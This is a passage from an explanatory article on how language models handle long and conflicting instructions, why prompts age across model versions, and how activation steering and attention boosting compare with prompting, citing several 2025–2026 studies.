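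The number of instructions a model can handle also depends on the kind of instruction. Kutomanov asked GPT-4o mini to replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules, and estimates that it could apply about 37 rules with 95% accuracy. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to about 18. In IFScale, the same model followed only 65.6% of the instructions when given 50. Kutomanov also reviews AgentIF, a test built from the long, mixed instructions of real applications, in which the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

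### When two instructions disagree

Long prompts also contain more conflicts, and better instruction following does not remove them. A list of n instructions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 instructions make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225. If one pair in a thousand conflicts, the chance of at least one conflict is about 4% with 10 instructions and 71% with 50. Many conflicts appear only in particular cases. For example, "Keep notices under forty words" and "include every date, time and instruction" can both be followed for months, until a notice has too many facts to fit in forty words.

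Instructions from different people can also conflict. Under OpenAI's rules, the developer's instruction should then take priority over the user's. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow this order. They put one rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as a system prompt requiring at least ten sentences and a user message requiring fewer than five. They also tested each pair with the rules swapped. The test covered 100 writing tasks, six kinds of conflict, and six models from the GPT-4o, Claude, Llama and Qwen families.

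The models followed a rule 75% to 91% of the time when it was the only one. When rules conflicted, the average share of answers that obeyed the system prompt ranged from 9.6% for Qwen to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini, which did slightly better than GPT-4o. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's share from 47.0% to 63.8% when the prompts were short, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% when they were longer and more natural.

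The models rarely mentioned the conflict. Llama 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of answers, and Qwen almost never did. Even when Llama 70B mentioned the conflict, it followed the user more often than the system prompt. A developer therefore couldn't rely on the models to point out a badly written rule.

All six models are now old. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, covering eight open-weight models, some much newer, and 41 kinds of conflict. The models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of conflicts, although all of them followed the same rules at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict.

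The researchers also put both rules in the user's message, in the same order, to test whether models were more likely to follow a rule in the system prompt. Moving the first rule into the system prompt made Gemma 4 31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it, but made two Llama models 26 and 29 points less likely to do so. A developer who moves an ignored rule into the system prompt may therefore make some models even less likely to follow it.

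Balp-Straffon and colleagues then examined the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. They trained a simple classifier on activations recorded just before the model began to answer, and it predicted which rule the model would follow with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two messages and which message contained which rule reached 80%, so the activations contained a good deal of extra information about the outcome.

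This does not necessarily mean that the model represents who has authority. A model about to answer in French presumably has some internal sign of French, regardless of who asked for it. The researchers accept that a model which produces both outcomes must encode the difference somehow. But they also changed the outcome. They averaged the directions that predicted it in four kinds of conflict and added the result to the model's activations, which raised obedience to the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% among coherent answers.

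The intervention barely improved obedience in two of the eight arrangements of rules. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised obedience to only 15.6%, so a direction that predicts the model's choice well may do little to change it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested the intervention on only one small model, and all the conflicts were about things like format and wording. Whether it would work for safety rules is unknown.

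Most developers have to resolve conflicting instructions by editing the text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models but can be more sensitive to guidance in the files it reads, and "strongly" recommends that developers audit those files. Several people may have written them for different purposes, so the files may contain contradictions, and a model that applies every line is more likely to be affected by these than one that overlooks some. Stating whose instructions take precedence helps when different sources conflict, but not when two lines by the same developer do.

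### Why prompts age

As the stricter reading in Opus 4.7 showed, an unedited prompt can work less well when the model changes. Suppose the developer of the manager's app found that an old model seldom checked the repairs calendar, and so wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST check the calendar". The emphasis made the old model check the calendar about as often as it should. A more responsive model may check it even when there is no need, such as when a resident asks where the bins are.

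Anthropic warns of this with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which respond more strongly to the system prompt than their predecessors did. It advises developers to replace "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...", and to remove lines such as "If in doubt, use [tool]".

A prompt can also become outdated when a model's defaults change. Anthropic's guide contains a long sample instruction against excessive bullet points and bold type. Anthropic now says that Claude Fable 5.1 uses less formatting by default, so the same instruction can remove structure that the content needs.

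A simple comparison shows when a standing instruction has outlived its use. Let r be the share of requests in which the instruction prevents an error, and L the cost of that error. Let w be the share in which it causes an error, and M the cost of that one. The instruction is worth keeping if

r × L > w × M

A rule prevents fewer errors in a better model, because the model would avoid many of them without help. If the model also follows instructions more faithfully, the rule may cause more errors. Suppose a rule prevents an error in 30% of requests with an old model and causes one in 5%. If a new model needs the rule in only 3% of requests, but the rule still causes an error in 5%, it now does more harm than good, assuming the two kinds of error are equally serious.

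### Claude Code's shorter system prompt

*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

One of the removed rules limited comments, the notes programmers write in code for other people to read. Under this rule, the model had to write none by default and keep any comment to one short line. Anthropic knew this was wrong for some requests, since a user may prefer more comments and very complex code may need a longer explanation. It accepted those errors because older models often wrote incorrect comments. Under the replacement, the model should write code that "reads like the surrounding code" and match its comments, naming and style.

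The old rule prescribed the same result for every project, whereas the new one has the model match the commenting already in the project. The new rule also has a weakness, because a model that matches a badly commented project will add more badly commented code. But a user who wants something different can now ask for it without contradicting the system prompt.

When Anthropic read transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, guidance files and user's message disagreed. The company says Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder before deciding what to do.

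Anthropic moved some of the removed text instead of deleting it. The instructions for code review and for checking finished work are now in separate files, which the model opens when it needs them, and some instructions about tools are now in the descriptions of those tools. So the model starts with far fewer instructions, but the total number may have fallen by much less than 80%.

Anthropic gives no scores, and coding evaluations can miss some kinds of harm. The company says it originally wrote strong rules to prevent disasters such as deleted files. If a missing rule matters in one request in a thousand, an evaluation of 500 tasks has only about a 39% chance of including such a request, and a test of whether code works may not detect a deleted file. "No measurable loss" is decent evidence that the rules weren't helping the model write working code, but much weaker evidence that they weren't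 preventing rare accidents.

### When vaguer prompts gave better code

Anthropic's experience suggests that extra instructions can be unnecessary. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reports cases in which removing a correct detail from the prompt led to a correct program.

The researchers took 164 short programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval and 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The competition problems are much more detailed, with a description, a list of limits, input and output formats, and worked examples. Where possible, the researchers made three altered versions of each problem: one with vaguer words, one with a constraint left out, and one with typing and formatting errors. Each of ten models wrote one program for each version, and the researchers used the original tests to check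 whether it was correct.

The table adds up the changes across all ten models. A program counts as fixed if it failed with the original prompt and passed with the altered one, and as broken if the reverse happened. The last row is the study's overall totals minus the other two rows.

| Change to the prompt | Short problems: fixed | Short problems: broken | Full problems: fixed | Full problems: broken |
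|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words | 79 | 195 | 411 | 430 |
| One constraint removed | 47 | 240 | 294 | 387 |
| Typing and formatting errors | – | – | 296 | 338 |

With short problems, removing a constraint broke about five programs for every one it fixed, and the average share of correct programs fell by 11.8 percentage points. With the full problems, that share fell by only 0.9 points, probably because the worked examples make up for missing wording, as they seemed to in Richter and Papadakis's tests.

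(Akli and colleagues give 0.89 fixes for every break when a constraint is removed from a full problem. That is the average of ten models' ratios, one of which is 2.0. The totals give 0.76.)

In one case, a model was asked to write a program that finds the shortest trip through a set of cities joined by roads. The right method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path between any two cities. In the sample, the roads add up to 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. With the original prompt, the model's program subtracted the longest single road instead, which is 4, and got 14. When the prompt left out the line limiting each road's length to a billion, the model used the right method.

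Akli and colleagues think that the limit, together with a warning about very large numbers, had led the model to recall a solution to some other problem. They examined the fixes by hand and found several such mechanisms. Among the fixes that came from removing a constraint, they attribute 39% to removing a line that had led the model to read the input in the wrong format, and 35% to removing one that had suggested the wrong algorithm. They also studied 52 fixes that came from vaguer wording, all by one small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. In 27% of these, new variable names seem to have stopped the model from recalling a memorised wrong solution, and in another 27%, more general terms, such as "network" for "graph", seem to have suggested a better method.

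These explanations are plausible but may account for only some of the fixes. The last row of the table shows that typing errors fixed 296 programs, almost exactly as many as removing a constraint did, even though typing errors remove no requirement. Many of the fixes may therefore come from the change in wording itself, which Hua and colleagues found can alter whether an answer is right.

The number of problems that improved in at least two models is close to what chance would produce, although the researchers' best argument against chance is that such problems exist. With vaguer words, 69 problems improved in at least two models, and about 60 would have if the 411 fixes had fallen on the 1,055 problems at random. With constraints removed, 27 did, and chance would give about 30.

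So the study doesn't give developers a reason to make prompts vague. It does show that a correct detail can mislead a model.

### Which details to keep

The most useful details are those that the model can't work out and that hold for every request the prompt covers. These usually concern the goal, the reader, the scope, any threshold, and the reason for a rule. The developer of the manager's app might write:

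> Residents read these notices on a board by the door, on their way out. Keep every date, time and instruction to residents. Apply each requested change to the whole notice. Stay under 80 words, because longer text has to be printed too small to read from a distance.

None of these lines corrects a habit of a particular model, so the developer can probably keep them after an upgrade. Including the reason for the 80-word limit also helps the model handle conflicts. If a notice has too many facts to fit, the model can suggest splitting it in two.

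A fixed procedure is riskier because it can be wrong for a request the developer didn't foresee. For example, "First write a greeting, then a joke, then the facts" would put a joke in a notice about a gas leak. Anthropic still recommends numbered steps when the order or completeness of the steps matters, such as when a model must check an address before sending an email.

Repeating instructions did help some older models. In MMMT-IF, another test that Kutomanov describes, repeating all the requirements at the end of a long conversation raised the share that models followed by 22.3 percentage points on average. Anthropic says that earlier Claude models also sometimes needed repeated instructions, but that it could delete the repeats for its newest models. Repeats also make a prompt harder to maintain. If a developer changes "80 words" to "60" in one place and forgets the other, the prompt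 will contain conflicting instructions.

A prohibition is worth removing if the model no longer does what it forbids, or if what it forbids is sometimes right. But "Never email residents without approval" is worth keeping even if the chance of a violation is tiny, because an unwanted email to the whole building would do so much harm.

Examples are harder to classify because Anthropic's advice about them varies. Its general guide calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, while its article on Claude Code says that examples of how to use a tool restrict what the newest models try. Both can be true if examples narrow the model's choices, which is useful for setting the style of a notice but harmful when the model has to work out how to do a task.

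Nobody seems to have tested these kinds of detail against one another, and much of the evidence about the newest models comes from the companies that make them. A developer can test her own prompt by deleting one line at a time and running the shortened prompt on saved requests. This test can miss the effect of lines meant for rare cases, because a small set of saved requests may not include those cases.

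## Steering through a model's internal activations

When a request for a friendlier notice produces jokes, a more precise word might have prevented them, or the model may link friendliness with joking so closely that any push towards one brings some of the other. Prompts can't easily separate these explanations, because the result of any prompt may depend on its wording. Activation steering can help, because it changes a model's behaviour without giving it an instruction.

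### Adding a direction

As a model processes a token, each layer passes its activations, usually thousands of numbers, to the next layer. The simplest common way to steer them has four steps:

1. Collect texts that show a trait and texts that lack it, such as friendly notices and official ones.
2. Run the model on all of them and record its activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each group and subtract, which gives a direction v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it).
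4. While the model writes a reply, add the direction at that layer, so that h' = h + a v.

Here h is the activation the model would otherwise have had, and a is the strength of the steering.

Suppose a layer's activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 2) for friendly notices and (1, 1) for official ones. Subtracting the official average from the friendly one gives v = (2, 1). With a = 0.5, adding av to an activation of (1.2, 0.8) gives (2.2, 1.3). If the second number rises with joking, the model will also joke more. This could easily happen if the friendly examples contained more jokes, since the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two groups. The method needs no instruction during generation, but the choice of example texts can bring in unwanted traits.

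It also needs access to the model's activations, so the manager can't use it in a chat app.

### Too weak or too strong

If the steering strength a is too small, the trait doesn't appear, and if it is too large, the text breaks down. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 traits at many strengths, using 50 prompts, and collected 1.4 million replies. In one example, the prompt is a question about what machine learning is, and the target is a reply with emojis. Weak steering gives a plain definition, suitable steering gives a definition with an emoji, and strong steering gives a row of emojis.

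As the steering strength increased, the share of successful replies rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, it was only 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the method. That average includes many strengths that were bound to be too weak or too strong, but the best strength also varied a lot between qualities and somewhat between prompts, so no single setting works everywhere. Steering succeeded 7% to 15% of the time for surface features such as emojis and capital letters, compared with 13% to 30% for more abstract qualities. This fits the poor results Xu and colleagues got when they used activation steering to produce exact words.

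A likely reason for the breakdown is that a large addition produces activations unlike any the model had in training, so the later layers never learned to handle them. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* but don't test it directly. They steered Llama 3 8B towards sadness and asked how it defined art. At a steering strength of 0.4, it gave a gloomy but sensible answer. At 0.6, it produced a long chain of phrases like "a sense of grief that is a sense of sorrow".

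Finding a good steering strength by trial and error means generating many full replies. Fan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict from a reply's first six tokens whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. They ran the model on those tokens with and without the added direction, and gave the classifier measurements of how the activations differed. With difference-of-means directions, its macro-F1 score was about 0.8 out of 1 on qualities from its training and about 0.72 on 30 new ones. Macro-F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and counts the three outcomes equally. The classifier caught at least 87% of the replies with too much steering, but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as too weakly steered.

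When the researchers used these predictions to choose up to 20 strengths to try, they found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as much text. But they counted a reply as a success if it showed the target quality and answered the prompt coherently, regardless of what else had changed.

### Steering 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They listed 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, initiative and admitting uncertainty, and built a direction for each in three open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Between 47 and 52 directions per model reliably changed the intended behaviour. They applied each of these at five strengths, all below the point where the text broke down. Another language model then scored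 every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, so merely disturbing the activations doesn't explain the results.

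A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Steering towards initiative or deeper explanation tended to increase other kinds of elaboration and reduce concision, and steering the other way had the opposite effect. Reply length explained at most 19% of the measured effects.

The side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

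This is awkward for the simplest version of the idea that side effects come from traits occurring together in the training text. If thorough texts admit uncertainty more often than other texts do, then texts that admit uncertainty must also be thorough more often, because

P(B | A) > P(B) exactly when P(A | B) > P(A)

A model that only reproduced such associations would show the same sign in both directions. The opposite signs must come from something else, either how the model processes the added direction or the examples used to build that direction.

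The lopsidedness also makes a common safety check unreliable. The check uses the angle between two directions to predict whether steering one behaviour will affect the other. The angle is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict opposite effects. Measures of this kind explained at most 23% of the variation, and a direction that looked unrelated to refusal could still change how often the model refused.

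Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. From ordinary replies, they learn a map W, which estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and a probe r for each behaviour, which detects it in those later activations. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

A positive result predicts an increase in behaviour j, and a negative result predicts a decrease. For the 10% of side effects that the forecast ranked as largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

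Side effects were less predictable than the researchers' phrase "largely predictable" suggests. The forecast rankings had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ones, while two halves of the measurements agreed at 0.79 to 0.91. These figures also exclude behaviours that the probes could not detect reliably. How readily a behaviour changed in general was a better predictor of the size of an effect than the forecast was. A developer still has to check for side effects, but can use the forecast to decide which behaviours to check first.

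The judge is another weak point. A second language model agreed closely with the judge's scores, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 main behaviours. Some of the measured side effects may therefore be changes that people wouldn't notice or would describe differently.

### Comparison with prompts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the first large comparison of the two methods, found that steering through activations did much worse than prompting. This suggests that imprecise words are not the main problem, since steering through activations doesn't rely on words. The researchers tried to work 500 concepts into the replies of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, answering the request and reading well, and the researchers combined them with a harmonic mean.

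Prompts scored 0.894 on average. ReFT-r1, which trains a direction on examples of the desired replies, scored 0.543, and difference-of-means directions scored 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features without using labelled examples, scored only 0.165. Increasing the strength of any internal method made replies less relevant to the request. Despite its low score, difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising and producing.

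Later work has narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the autoencoder features more carefully and came close to the scores for LoRA, a form of further training that takes relatively little compute. But they kept only the features that seemed most promising for steering, and the results still fell short of prompting. They note that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because the model's makers trained it to follow prompts.

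Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, partly reversed the result by training an internal method to imitate prompts. Their best version, A-PSR, acts on every layer and adjusts the steering strength for each token. On one part of AxBench, it scored 0.871 with the smaller Gemma, against 0.731 for prompts, and 1.120 with the larger one, against 1.075. With the smaller model, however, relevance dropped noticeably. The 9B model still followed more instructions about format with a prompt (86%) than with the best internal method (72%). Combining the two methods raised this to as much as 93%.

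*Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested whether such gains hold when the evaluation includes more side effects. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on the same two Gemma models. It measures knowledge, maths, bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse, as well as fluency and relevance. The table shows average changes on 0–2 scales for English requests to the 2B model.

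| Method | Gain in showing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR produces the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but reduces relevance by over four times as much. Difference of means lost nearly as much in relevance as it gained. With requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, difference of means still gained 0.31, but its losses in relevance and fluency rose to about 0.6 each.

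Across eleven measures of side effects, damage generally increased with the strength of the target quality. On both models, any activation method that produced a stronger effect than the prompt also did more damage overall. The methods could still be useful to a developer who accepts the damage to get an effect that her prompt can't produce. The overall figure also weights all eleven measures equally, which wouldn't suit every app.

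Weak steering sometimes improved a measure unrelated to the target, and reversing the direction removed the improvement or turned it into a decline. General damage to the model would not depend on the direction in this way, so this result supports the idea that the model links the traits internally.

### Raising attention to the instruction

Another internal method increases an instruction's influence without changing its wording. When a model processes a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much information it takes from that token. Guardieiro and colleagues add a constant B to the scores from which the model computes the weights of the instruction's tokens. This multiplies those weights by e^B before the model scales all the weights to add up to 1.

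Suppose the words "make this notice shorter and friendlier" receive 10% of the attention and the notice receives 90%. If e^B is 5, the instruction's share rises to

(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9) ≈ 36%

At 19, near the top of the range the researchers tried, it reaches 68%. That leaves only 32% for the notice, and the model could lose the facts it was supposed to keep.

On Llama 3 8B, the method, InstABoost, raised success on persona tasks from 86% with the instruction alone to 92.5%, and on emotion tasks from 69% to 88%. The best methods that added a direction reached 59% and 53%, respectively. InstABoost did no better than the instruction alone on truthfulness and general questions, and was slightly less successful at avoiding toxic text, though that difference was well within the margin of error.

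A similar method, SpotLight, guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. With a minimum of 40%, the model responded to the question about art by describing its own deep sadness, without discussing art. InstABoost kept its answers relevant even at high settings in this test. But paying more attention to "friendlier" wouldn't help the model work out which meaning the manager had in mind, and could make it joke more.

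### Whether prompts take the same route

Prompts also affect a model's output by changing its activations. Heyman and Vandeputte measured these changes by running a model on the same reply with and without the prompt that had produced it, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas the usual method of steering adds the same amount at every token.

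One test compared steering with prompting in Llama 3.2 3B, using prompts for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily). Adding a constant direction at one layer at first made the model's activations less similar to the prompted ones than they were without steering. The similarity increased in later layers, so steering and prompting may partly converge. A-PSR, trained to imitate prompts, matched the prompt's effect from the tenth layer onwards more closely than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

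Side effects also appear without an instruction, so imprecise wording can't be their only cause. The manager's jokes may not come from the same internal links, though, because an added direction can cause side effects by carrying over accidental features of its examples or producing activations that no prompt would. Researchers could test this directly by prompting the same three models for each of the 67 behaviours and comparing the side effects with those that Ong and colleagues measured. If a prompt for thoroughness made a model admit more uncertainty, and a prompt for admitting uncertainty made it less thorough, the side effects of prompts and added directions would probably share a cause.
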